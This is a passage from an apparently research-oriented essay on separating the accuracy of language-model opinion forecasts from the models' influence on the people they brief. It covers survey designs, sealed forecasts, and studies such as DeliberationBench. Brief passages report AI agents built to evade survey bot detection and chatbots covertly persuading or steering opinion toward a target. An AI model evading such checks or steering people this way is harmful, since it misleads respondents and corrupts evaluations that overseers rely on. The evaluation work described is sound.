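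Some of the failures probably came from people who pasted text or looked up answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower rates, with AI agents at or below 1% everywhere except MTurk, where they made up 11 to 16%. The responses detected on MTurk looked more like those of traditional bots than of language models. Differences in how carefully humans answered mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance, so noise is probably a bigger problem than AI contamination on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific funded this research and made the detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues, using their own tests, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific.

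Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent able to complete one survey is far from being able to join a panel unnoticed, because it would also need a credible account history. Cost is another barrier. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent whose designer knew all the detection tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone who wanted the payment, though perhaps not someone who wanted to change the result.

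Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing false respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably. The safest option is probably to invite randomly chosen people and interview them face to face. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, this virtually eliminates AI respondents. It also lets organizers see whether anyone consults a phone.

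### Views and sources from outside the study

Many people have talked to chatbots for years before a study begins. In a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least once a week. Presumably far fewer have asked it about congestion charges, and Velez and colleagues found that covert arguments had little effect in ordinary use. But participants who picked up the predictor's view from a chatbot would bring the result closer to the forecast, even if they then read a briefing written by people. Organizers can ask about AI use beforehand and compare heavy and light users of similar age, education and politics. If heavy users are closer to the forecast, that is a warning sign, although the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways.

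Writers of the independent briefing may also introduce model text by using search results that a model summarized, drawing on articles that a model drafted, or letting a chatbot do some of the writing. There is no good estimate of how often this happens. In a related area, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed some written by language models. Such contamination makes the independent briefing more like the predictor's, so a comparison between them understates the predictor's influence.

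Humans and models can also rely on the same bad source. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented survey data. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring seven AI platforms and found the firm's polls in answers about 15 election races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had also used them. Organizers can reduce this risk by having writers work without AI tools, record their sources, and trace important claims to original documents such as traffic counts or the text of a law.

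### Past results in the training data

A predictor also looks more accurate than it is if it has already seen the result, as with the well-known Shin-Kori poll. Prior exposure is less likely for obscure results. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, none of three models could reliably recall a specialized medical panel's results.

The spinal surgery researchers turned off web search and asked the models for details of the panel's report, including the percentage of experts who had endorsed particular items. They also asked about an item they had made up. GPT-5.2 got one real percentage right, but it gave the same number for the invented item, so this was probably a default guess that happened to be correct. This control is easy to copy, but a model that can't state a result on request may still have learned something from it, so registering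 a forecast before the deliberation is better protection.

A model can legitimately use evidence from other deliberations in a forecast, such as how residents of another city responded to a congestion charge. But some of this evidence may come from self-confirming studies. If the city publishes its 67% result, later models may learn it as a fact about what informed residents think. That would make them even more likely to predict high support and to write briefings that favor the charge.

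### When everyone has been exposed

Exposure during a session is fairly easy to study because organizers can give some people a different briefing. Exposure over several years is harder to study because there may be no unexposed people to compare with. Even people who never use chatbots talk to people who do, and read news that journalists wrote with AI. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people already use words that language models favor, such as "delve", more often than they used to.

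Suppose an independent briefing would have produced 55% support, but years of contact with similar models have raised that to 61%. A randomized comparison would correctly measure the extra influence of the predictor's briefing, but it would miss those 6 points because they are present in both groups. The forecast of 70% would seem 9 points too high instead of 15. It is debatable whether 61% is the wrong benchmark. It accurately describes residents as they are now, and newspapers and television have shaped opinion in the same gradual way, but it no longer measures what people would conclude without the models' influence.

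Organizers could use older data. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) used surveys from before 2020 because people must have written every answer. The answers in a deliberative poll from that period must also have come from people, but opinions may have changed since, many current questions didn't exist then, and the predictor may have been trained on the results.

People who rarely use AI are another possible comparison group. Their answers are current, but they probably differ from other residents in age, work and attitudes to technology, which could affect their views on congestion charges. They are also exposed to AI indirectly, and their number is likely to shrink.

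A developer could instead train a model only on text from before chatbots became common. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) is a precedent for controlling a predictor's training text. Its researchers trained small models on particular news sources and used them to predict answers to surveys about Covid-19. The predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real answers, compared with 0.27 for the same kind of model without this training. A model trained only on old text couldn't have picked up opinions from other models, but it would lack information about recent events and would share any slant in the older text with today's models. The participants would also still be just as exposed to AI.

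## Experiments that separate accuracy from influence

The city needs two numbers to judge the 70% forecast in the congestion-charge example. The *prediction error* estimates the forecast's true error. It is the forecast minus support among people who read an independent briefing, which here is 70 − 55, or 15 points. The *influence effect* is support among people who read the predictor's briefing minus support among those who read the independent one, which is 67 − 55, or 12 points.

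A study with one arm measures only the 3-point gap between the forecast and the answers of people who read the predictor's briefing. That gap is the prediction error minus the influence effect, so the study can't determine either one.

An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. In each of five rounds, 201 people chose between taking only box B and taking both boxes A and B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that they would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The prediction was always "only B" for some randomly chosen participants and always "both" for the rest. Although the predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people who kept finding box B empty started taking both boxes. Someone who saw only the accuracy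 figures might have concluded that the AI was learning.

### The core design

The city can measure both quantities by comparing several randomly assigned groups.

1. The predictor forecasts how many residents would support the charge after an independent briefing. The organizers seal this forecast.
2. The organizers write down the survey questions, the main comparison and the method of analysis.
3. They survey the participants, then assign each one at random to a briefing by the predictor, a briefing by a different model, a briefing by people, or no briefing.
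4. Everyone answers the same questions again.
5. Analysts who don't know which arm is which compare the answers.

The table gives invented results for the four arms.

| Arm | Support | Difference from the independent arm | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's briefing | 67% | +12 | The influence effect |
| Different model's briefing | 60% | +5 | That model's slant, including any it shares with the predictor |
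| Independent briefing by people | 55% | 0 | |
| No briefing | 45% | −10 | The effect of the independent briefing, with its sign reversed |

Drift (α) is the influence effect divided by the prediction error, which gives 12/15, or 0.8. With 500 people in each arm, sampling error puts the influence effect between about 6 and 18 points and α between about 0.5 and 1.1. The ratio becomes unreliable when the forecast is nearly right. If the predictor had forecast 57%, the prediction error would be 2 points, which is less than the margin of error, and the organizers should report the influence effect without α.

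The independent arm resembles a hold-out set in medical research, a group of patients who receive no risk score from a model. Developers can retrain the model on these patients because its predictions haven't affected their treatment. But a patient without a score may miss useful treatment, and *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ethical questions this raises. Residents who read a different briefing about a congestion charge risk much less than these patients.

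Each arm also needs more than one briefing. Suppose support varies with a standard deviation of 3 points between briefings by equally careful writers. With one briefing per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of more than 4 points, however many people read each briefing. Ten briefings per arm would reduce that to 1.3 points.

### Keeping the forecast sealed

*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) describes a strict version of sealing. On October 18, 2026, the researchers froze their models, scripts and decision rules and recorded a *hash* of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Two days later, a script downloaded the test data, made all the forecasts without reading the outcomes, hashed the forecasts, and only then scored them. The researchers had also recorded which results they expected.

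The price spikes had already happened by then, so the seal depended on the script not using them. The city can do better by publishing the hash before any resident reads a briefing. A carefully sealed test can still be uninformative, though. The electricity test period contained only five spikes, on three days, and the researchers acknowledged that their protocol had overstated the chance of detecting an effect.

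Hospitals do something similar in a *silent trial*, where a model makes predictions about current patients but doctors can't see the predictions. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on earlier data to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers traced the drop to problems such as a different image format and mix of ages, fixed them, and got the AUC back to between 0.85 and 0.91. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review of silent trials found huge differences in how researchers run them. The organizers of a validation study should therefore specify who can open the forecast and when.

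The organizers should probably also avoid telling residents that a forecast exists. In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar in box A when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, even though they didn't know what the prediction was. When people believed a random wheel had filled box B, 26 of 100 gave up the dollar. Money depended on the prediction in that experiment, which isn't true in a survey, so the effect on residents might be much smaller. But the organizers lose nothing by waiting until the end to tell them.

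### Keeping the arms comparable

If every arm gets the same questions, their wording can't explain a difference between arms. But the comparison also can't detect a slant in the questions. If the predictor wrote them and its wording added 4 points in every arm, the influence effect would still be 12 points, but the prediction error would shrink from 15 to 11. Someone other than the predictor should write the questions, or the organizers can randomize between two wordings.

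Analysts need to not know which arm each answer came from, because they decide which answers to exclude and how to classify comments like "fine, but fix the buses first". A volume from the National Academies classifies experimenters' expectations as a source of systematic bias, which a larger sample doesn't average out. Written answers can reveal the arm if residents repeat phrases from their briefing, so the yes-or-no question is a safer main outcome.

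It also helps to hide early results from anyone who deals with participants. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes a study in which twelve experimenters each tested six people. For some experimenters, the first two people were accomplices who gave the expected answers, and the four real participants who followed then gave answers closer to what the experimenter expected. Experimenters whose accomplices gave unexpected answers got answers further from their expectations from the real participants too.

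### Matching the briefings

A difference between arms might come from the amount of information people read instead of its slant. If each extra fact was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, ten extra facts could account for 3 of the 12 points. Organizers can reduce this problem by making the briefings similar in length, reading level and number of facts.

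Matching can't control which facts a summary includes, or their order or wording. For example, making the two summaries of another city's congestion charge equally long would not make Summary A mention the low-income drivers or Summary B mention the faster buses. Those choices are a large part of what the study is supposed to measure.

Matching can also remove useful content. The predictor's briefing might be longer because it includes an explanation that the law reserves the money for buses. If the organizers cut that explanation to match the human briefing, they would measure the influence of a briefing nobody plans to use. They could instead give one group the predictor's original briefing and another group the matched version. The difference in support between the groups would show the effect of the editing, but not whether it came from the change in length or content.

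### Estimating drift across many questions

On a single question, an α of 0.8 could be a coincidence. The predictor's briefings might raise support for every policy by 12 points, whatever the forecast. To find out whether its briefings tend to pull people toward its forecasts, the organizers need many questions, including some where the forecast is too low. They can then fit a line through the results:

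influence effect = c + α × prediction error

Here c is any constant push toward support, and α is the slope. If the briefings always add 12 points, c is 12 and α is zero.

Fitting this line with the same independent arm in both calculations gives a positive slope even when the predictor has no influence. If the independent arm happens to include too many skeptics on one question, it might show 50% support instead of 55%. The prediction error and the influence effect will then both look 5 points too high, because both are calculated by subtracting that number. On another question, chance may make both too low. Across many questions, the two will seem to rise and fall together.

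Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling*. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects of Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation Techniques* describes a version with the opposite sign, which arises when researchers compare people's starting scores with their later improvement. A starting score that is high by chance makes the improvement look smaller, so the slope comes out negative. Because of this mistake, many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high pressure. The pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis, according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable and Subsequent Change Over Time*.

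The solution is to split the independent arm at random into halves, A and B. The organizers use half A to calculate the influence effect and half B to calculate the prediction error. A chance excess of skeptics in one half now affects only one of the two quantities, so the false slope disappears. Noise in half B still makes the slope too shallow, because it scatters the prediction errors. The organizers can correct this too, with a ratio of covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together across questions:

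α = Cov(M − A, F − B) / Cov(F − A, F − B)

F is the forecast, M is support after the predictor's briefing, and A and B are support in the two halves. The table shows the average estimates for 100 people in each arm, split into halves of 50, if the predictor's true errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Method | Estimate if α is 0 | Estimate if α is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole independent arm in both calculations | 0.20 | 0.84 |
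| Separate halves | 0 | 0.53 |
| Separate halves, with the correction | 0 | 0.80 |

The false slope is worse for more accurate predictors. If the true errors had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, a predictor with no influence would appear to have a drift of 0.5. With the corrected method and 40 questions, the margin of error would be roughly 0.2 if α is 0.8, and 0.3 if α is zero. Slants unrelated to the forecasts would widen that margin.

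### A direct test of steering

If a briefing's author knows the forecast, the organizers can test whether this knowledge changes what readers conclude. They randomly tell the author that either about 40% or about 70% of residents will end up supporting the charge. The author writes many briefings under each condition, and residents who haven't seen either number read them. If support is 58% after the briefings written with the 40% forecast and 64% after those written with the 70% forecast, a 30-point difference in the forecast has produced a 6-point difference in support, which is a steering slope of 0.2.

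The organizers need to assign forecasts at random. They can't just compare topics for which the predictor really forecast high or low support, because the topics themselves differ. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) makes the same point about predictions in general. In its method, a coin flip decides whether each case gets a prediction of yes or no, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes. The method was developed for use before anyone trains or releases a model. It assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss steering if some readers moved toward the forecast and others moved away.

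Rosenthal summarizes three experiments in which a total of 30 experimenters asked about 375 people to rate photos of faces from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Most people would normally rate these faces as neutral. Half of the experimenters had been told to expect average ratings of about +5 and the other half about −5, but they all read the same instructions aloud. In every experiment, each experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any experimenter who expected low ones. If experimenters can get such different results while reading identical instructions, then a study in which a moderator or chatbot talks to residents must hide the forecast from the moderator or chatbot as well as match the briefings' text.

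Experimenters who had extra incentives or more explicit instructions to bias their results tended to get ratings in the opposite direction. A model that notices a suspicious number in its instructions might also overcorrect.

Recommendation systems provide another precedent, although in this case people see the forecast themselves. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), researchers altered the ratings displayed for television programs. Viewers' own ratings followed the displayed ones, and the effect grew linearly with the size of the alteration, which supports using a linear formula for drift. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so an author may ignore a forecast that it finds implausible.

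The choice of forecasts limits what the organizers can conclude. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that random variation reveals the effects of only those predictions that could have occurred. A test with forecasts of 40% and 70% would not show the effect of a 95% forecast unless the organizers assumed that the linear relationship extends that far. They could instead add random noise to the real forecast, which would cover a range of values.

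A steering slope of zero doesn't rule out influence. Giving the author a different number might not change the beliefs that shape both the briefing and the real forecast, so the organizers would still need the independent arm.

### How many people the study needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

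| Support in the two arms | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 55% and 67% | 259 |
| 58% and 64% | 1,037 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,336 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a simpler formula, under which a study needs only about 720 people per group to tell 60% from 65%. At that size, the expected difference barely reaches statistical significance, so a real study would miss it about half the time. Their simulations also show that even a study with 10,000 people per group can't reliably detect a difference when the two rates are nearly equal.

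To show that the predictor has little influence, organizers have to show that its effect is smaller than a limit they chose in advance. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. If support is near 55%, the limit is 5 percentage points in either direction, and the predictor has no real influence, the test needs about 1,700 people per arm.

Adjusting for people's answers to the initial survey can reduce the required sample. If their answers before and after the briefing have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment cuts the sample roughly in half, from 1,471 to about 750.

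Group discussion increases the required sample size, because people who talk to each other end up with similar views and their answers are no longer independent. The correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between the final answers of two members of the same group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the sample from 1,471 people per arm to about 2,130.

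Li and colleagues handled this by making the group the unit of analysis, so their 1,173 participants counted as 391 groups. They aimed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which would take about 175 groups per arm in a plain comparison of two arms. They had about 130 per arm, but adjusting for initial views and demographics, as they did, can make up some of the shortfall. They also formed each group from people in the same arm. If a city mixed arms within groups, residents who had read the predictor's briefing would pass its arguments to the others, and the influence effect would look too small.

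### Opposed briefings

Organizers can give everyone the best case for the charge and the best case against it, in random order, instead of one balanced text. This doesn't guarantee balance, because the predictor may write a stronger case for the side it expects to win. But if the predictor and a team of people each write both cases, the organizers can pair a case for the charge with a case against it in four ways. In this invented example, the results add up to the same 12 points.

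| | People's case against | Predictor's case against |
|---|---|---|
| **People's case for** | 55% | 58% |
| **Predictor's case for** | 64% | 67% |

The predictor's case for the charge adds 9 points and its weaker case against adds 3. Most of the influence therefore comes from the case for the charge, and the organizers can look for the reason in that text. The reason might be a better argument, a fact that the human writers missed, or an exaggeration. The experiment can't distinguish between these or reveal a consideration that both sides left out.

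A simpler version gives some residents only the case for the charge and others only the case against. The gap in support between the two groups shows how easily opinion on the topic moves. If it is only 3 points, a large influence effect is unlikely, and the organizers can spend their money on a different topic.

### Free choice of sources

In ordinary life, people choose what to read. Organizers can imitate this by offering some residents the predictor's briefing alongside other sources and offering the rest only the other sources. The comparison measures the effect of making the briefing available, which the city would want to know before putting it on its website. It doesn't measure the effect of reading the briefing. If 60% of residents opened the briefing and it moved each of them by 12 points, average support would rise by only 7.2 points, and the organizers would need about 730 people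 per arm instead of 259.

They can estimate the effect of reading the briefing by dividing the 7.2 points by the 60% who read it, provided that the offer affected only people who opened it. Comparing residents who opened the briefing with those who didn't wouldn't isolate this effect, since the two groups probably differed beforehand.

Exposure can also be much lower than the organizers expect. Velez and colleagues added economics stories and conversation suggestions partway through their study, and estimated that without them it would have taken 11 more weeks to expose the same share of people to the covert arguments. Exposure also differed by side. Among people whose chatbot was supposed to argue for basic income, 65% had at least one conversation that mentioned the policy, compared with 56% of those whose chatbot was supposed to argue against it. A free-choice study can therefore show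 unequal effects even if the arguments on both sides are equally strong.

### Delayed follow-up

Surveying everyone again after a few weeks shows whether the gap between the arms lasts. The follow-up must also include the independent arm, because the effect of useful information fades too. In Velez and colleagues' social media experiment, 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the same share of the congestion-charge gap remained, it would be about 7.2 points, so the follow-up would also need around 730 people per arm. Some participants will drop out, as in the social media analysis, where the sample fell from 2,922 to 2,504. If more people drop out of one arm than another, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

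In a stronger version, half of each arm also reads the other arm's briefing before the follow-up. Suppose residents who read the predictor's briefing first and those who read the independent one first both end at 60%. Then reading a briefing first gave it no lasting advantage. If the groups instead end at 64% and 57%, people are holding on to what they read first, and a correction after the study wouldn't fully undo the predictor's influence. In either case, the organizers still need the residents who read only the independent briefing to learn what people would think after reading it alone.

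### Studies that have run parts of the design

No published study seems to have run the full design, with sealed forecasts, a predictor's briefing and an independent briefing in randomly assigned arms, but several have run parts of it.

Some experiments measure accuracy without influence. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated people with 526 registered voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. The poll's organizers supplied balanced briefing materials, so no language model shaped the real participants' views. The researchers asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as particular people before and after a briefing. They withheld the models' earlier answers because the real participants hadn't seen theirs. Jang and colleagues' simulation of the Shin-Kori poll is similar. Both studies can estimate prediction error, although the models may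 have learned the results of these old polls in training. They can't estimate the influence effect, because no real participant read a briefing written by the model making the predictions.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the closest study to the full design. It measured how 4,088 Americans changed their views on policy proposals after talking to one of six language models. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

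On average, opinions on a proposal tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly beneficial. But the similarity was only in the averages. In the America in One Room polls, participants' views became less spread out and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. After the conversations with models, views were slightly more spread out, though the increase wasn't significantly different from the travel group's, and the gap between the parties hadn't shrunk.

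The study has an influence arm and a control arm, but its independent arm consists of different people who deliberated years earlier. Opinions may have changed since then for other reasons. The polls also included group discussion and questions to experts, so a difference in results could come from the format instead of the source of information. If the models had learned the polls' published results, they might have steered people toward those results, which would make their influence look like independent deliberation. Nobody recorded the models' forecasts, so the study can't show whether people moved toward them.

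Researchers could turn this study into a test of self-confirming validation while keeping most of its design. Before the conversations, they would ask each model to forecast the outcome for every proposal and seal the forecasts. They would also randomly assign some participants to read materials written by people. If they split the independent arm in two, the 65 proposals would provide enough data points to estimate α across questions.

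## Human deliberation and human-written briefings as comparisons

Deliberative polls are the best-known source of briefings that could be used in the independent arm of a validation study. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and the Stanford laboratory that specializes in it has run more than 150 polls.

### How a deliberative poll works

Organizers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend event. Those who accept get a briefing that sets out the main arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, they discuss the proposals in small groups with a trained moderator, and each group chooses questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone privately answers the interview questions again. The groups don't have to reach a verdict, which reduces the pressure to conform.

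Stanford's online polls replace the moderator with software. According to *Beyond Polarization*, it gives each speaker up to 45 seconds before moving to the next person. Software that only manages turns is unlikely to favor a forecast, but organizers should check that it doesn't also suggest arguments.

Organizers usually recruit an advisory committee whose members hold opposing views to check drafts of the briefing. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, describe doing this for a poll in Tanzania about newly discovered natural gas. They first met with experts and political leaders to choose the policy questions. Their briefing was a 30-minute video. Researchers, the gas industry, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties gave input on the script and approved it.

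Opponents are good at checking each other's work because each side has a reason to look for errors that hurt it. But they may miss an assumption they all share, and some may prefer to leave a subject out. The Tanzanian government was resisting publication of gas contracts at the time, and its agencies were among those approving the script.

### Briefings alone and briefings with discussion

Two experiments separated the effect of the briefing from the effect of the event. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran the first in Connecticut in 2002 and reported it in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). The 133 participants received briefing materials on two local issues, the future of an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. At the event, half of the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the same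 questions before the event, after the first session and at the end.

The table shows average changes in attitude on scales from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean a move toward voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing instead of local control, or toward ending airport service instead of expanding it.

| Change in attitude | Groups that discussed revenue sharing first | Groups that discussed the airport first |
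|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, by the end of the first session | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| Revenue sharing, from then until the end | 0.090 | 0.318 |
| Airport, by the end of the first session | 0.085 | 0.168 |

People who had the briefing on revenue sharing but hadn't yet discussed it at the event barely changed their views on average. Once they discussed it, they moved about as far as the others had. Attitudes toward the airport changed less overall, and the difference between the two halves could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Farrar and colleagues think this is because people already knew more about the airport. The main local newspaper had covered it in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven mentions of revenue sharing.

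The Tanzanian experiment was larger, with about 2,000 adults. Sandefur and colleagues showed the video to 702 of them and also invited 401 of those to a two-day event. Several weeks later, people who had only seen the video knew slightly more about the gas (0.13 standard deviations), but their opinions hadn't changed significantly on any of the five policy topics. Those invited to the event had become more supportive of selling gas abroad and spending the revenue on social services, and less supportive of handing out cash. Each of these opinions had shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations. They had also become slightly more supportive of independent oversight, but their views on saving the revenue hadn't changed.

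These results suggest that a carefully vetted human briefing has little net influence when people only read or watch it. They don't rule out influence by the people who write briefings, since a one-sided video might have changed opinions. The organizers also influence the event by choosing the questions and experts. Neither experiment separated the small-group discussions from the expert sessions, so either could account for most of the change.

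Moderators seem to have had little influence on the discussions in Tanzania. Sandefur and colleagues assigned moderators to groups at random and found no relationship between a moderator's opinions and how the group's opinions changed. Moderators also didn't distort their descriptions of what their groups thought toward their own views. This is reassuring about human summarizers, but it may depend on the moderators' instructions to stay mostly passive. In an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, group leaders strongly influenced discussions of oil revenue.

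A validation study has to use the same format in every arm. If support for the congestion charge ends at 47% among residents who only read a human briefing and at 67% among residents who talk to the predictor, the 20-point gap combines the effect of the source with the effect of having a conversation. Organizers could avoid this by having both arms read a text and then discuss it in groups.

### DeliberationBench

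In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues judged chatbots' influence by the results of earlier deliberative polls. They reason that people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair way to think it through. To see the models' default behavior, the researchers instructed the models only to keep their names secret. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Of the 65 proposals, 36 were about how chatbots should behave, and the other 29 were about US taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The table gives the results for each set. A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were really none.

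| | US policy proposals | Chatbot proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Association with changes in the polls, people who discussed the proposals | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with changes in the polls, people who discussed travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| Change in the spread of opinion after discussing the proposals (standard deviation, 0–10 scale) | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The positive associations are evidence that the models don't push people in arbitrary directions. If they did, the changes would have no reason to resemble those in the polls. The travel group supports this interpretation, but less strongly than the p-values suggest, because it was only a third as large as the other group and a real association would have been harder to detect. A shared slant could also produce a match, since a poll's materials and a model that both favored government action would tend to move people in the same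 direction.

Agreement in direction is also weak evidence of agreement in size. In the congestion-charge example, the independent briefing and the predictor's both raise support, so the predictor's would score well on this measure despite overshooting by 12 points. A correlation across proposals has a similar weakness, because it would stay the same if a model added 10 points of support to every proposal.

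The increase in the spread of opinion was not clearly different from the travel group's (p = 0.07), and the fall of 0.13 in the polls may not be entirely due to deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* examined an international poll about chatbots, and DeliberationBench includes that poll's US participants. The *variance*, another measure of spread, typically fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who only answered the survey twice. In a poll from the previous year, the variance fell more among people who didn't deliberate.

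The contrast is clearer in the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed only in the polls (by 0.31 points). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

Another possible reason is that chatbot users don't hear from other members of the public. *Beyond Polarization* analyzed 6,232 statements from another deliberative poll and found that when a group's statements were more supportive of a proposal, its members moved further toward it, even those who hadn't spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. The analysis doesn't prove that the statements caused the changes, but it suggests that people in a poll respond to one another as well as to the briefing. A chatbot could therefore move average opinion in the same direction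 as a poll for different reasons.

Hewitt and colleagues also compared the six models on each of the 12 topics and found a significant difference only on emissions targets (p = 0.01). With 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that low even if the models don't differ. Participants still rated the models differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate and enjoyable, and GPT-5 less so on most measures. Organizers therefore can't use people's impressions of a model to judge how much it influenced them.

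The polls can also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon.

They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. Such a model could learn which way opinion moved on each proposal and steer people that way without informing them any better. Its score would rise for much the same reason as in self-confirming validation, with the poll result in place of the forecast. Training would also penalize a model for giving people better information than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially where a model's influence benefits the company that made it. Such a benefit could easily arise with the chatbot proposals, one of which is about using people's online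 activity to personalize answers.

### Chatbots compared with internet search

Another possible comparison is letting people look things up for themselves. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), and the other two served as a comparison.

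Doing research made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. Both groups moved toward progressive views by similar amounts, which matters for validation because someone who saw only the chatbot group might have blamed the whole shift on the chatbot's political lean.

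The estimate for political views is fairly imprecise, though. The data are compatible with a shift among chatbot users from about half to 1.7 times the size of the shift among search users. The models and the search results could also share a slant.

In separate experiments with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the large effects in other persuasion experiments. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have moved some people toward true statements and others away from them, and these effects could have cancelled out in the average.

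Other evidence on learning is mixed. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found broadly similar results for ChatGPT and Google when people researched crime rates and vaccine safety. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports that people using GPT-4o thought they had learned more than Google News users did, but were worse at recognizing misinformation.

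Internet search is also becoming less useful as an independent comparison. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with AI-free internet search, but note that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries. An organizer who wants a comparison group that uses search would have to turn these summaries off or give people a fixed collection of pages to search.

### Independence matters more than neutrality

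Using human briefings as the standard invites the objection that people are biased too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". The Tanzanian poll shows how hard it is to rule out bias. Participants moved toward selling gas abroad, which economists recommended, and toward opposing cash payments, as the local elite did. They may have heard good arguments, or the experts who helped plan the poll may have passed on their own opinions. But participants didn't adopt every orthodox view, since they didn't come to favor saving the revenue, a policy long associated with the International Monetary Fund.

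The main purpose of the independent briefing is to show how much the study's result depends on the predictor. The briefing doesn't have to be neutral for that, but it does have to be independent of the predictor, so any slant it has should be no more likely to favor the forecast than to oppose it. This objection would be serious if the briefing instead had to reveal exactly what perfectly informed residents would think.

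The table shows what the city would conclude about its 70% forecast from different comparison briefings. Support after the predictor's own briefing is 67% in every case.

| Comparison briefing | Support | Estimated prediction error | Estimated influence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no slant | 55% | 15 points | 12 points |
| Human, slanted against the charge | 50% | 20 points | 17 points |
| Human, slanted toward the charge | 60% | 10 points | 7 points |
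| Model whose slant closely resembles the predictor's | 64.6% | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |

With either slanted human briefing, the city would get the wrong numbers but still discover that the forecast was too high and that the predictor's briefing had raised support. The similar model's briefing would hide most of the problem. Human slants can also cancel out over many questions, while a slant shared with the predictor keeps making its forecasts look better.

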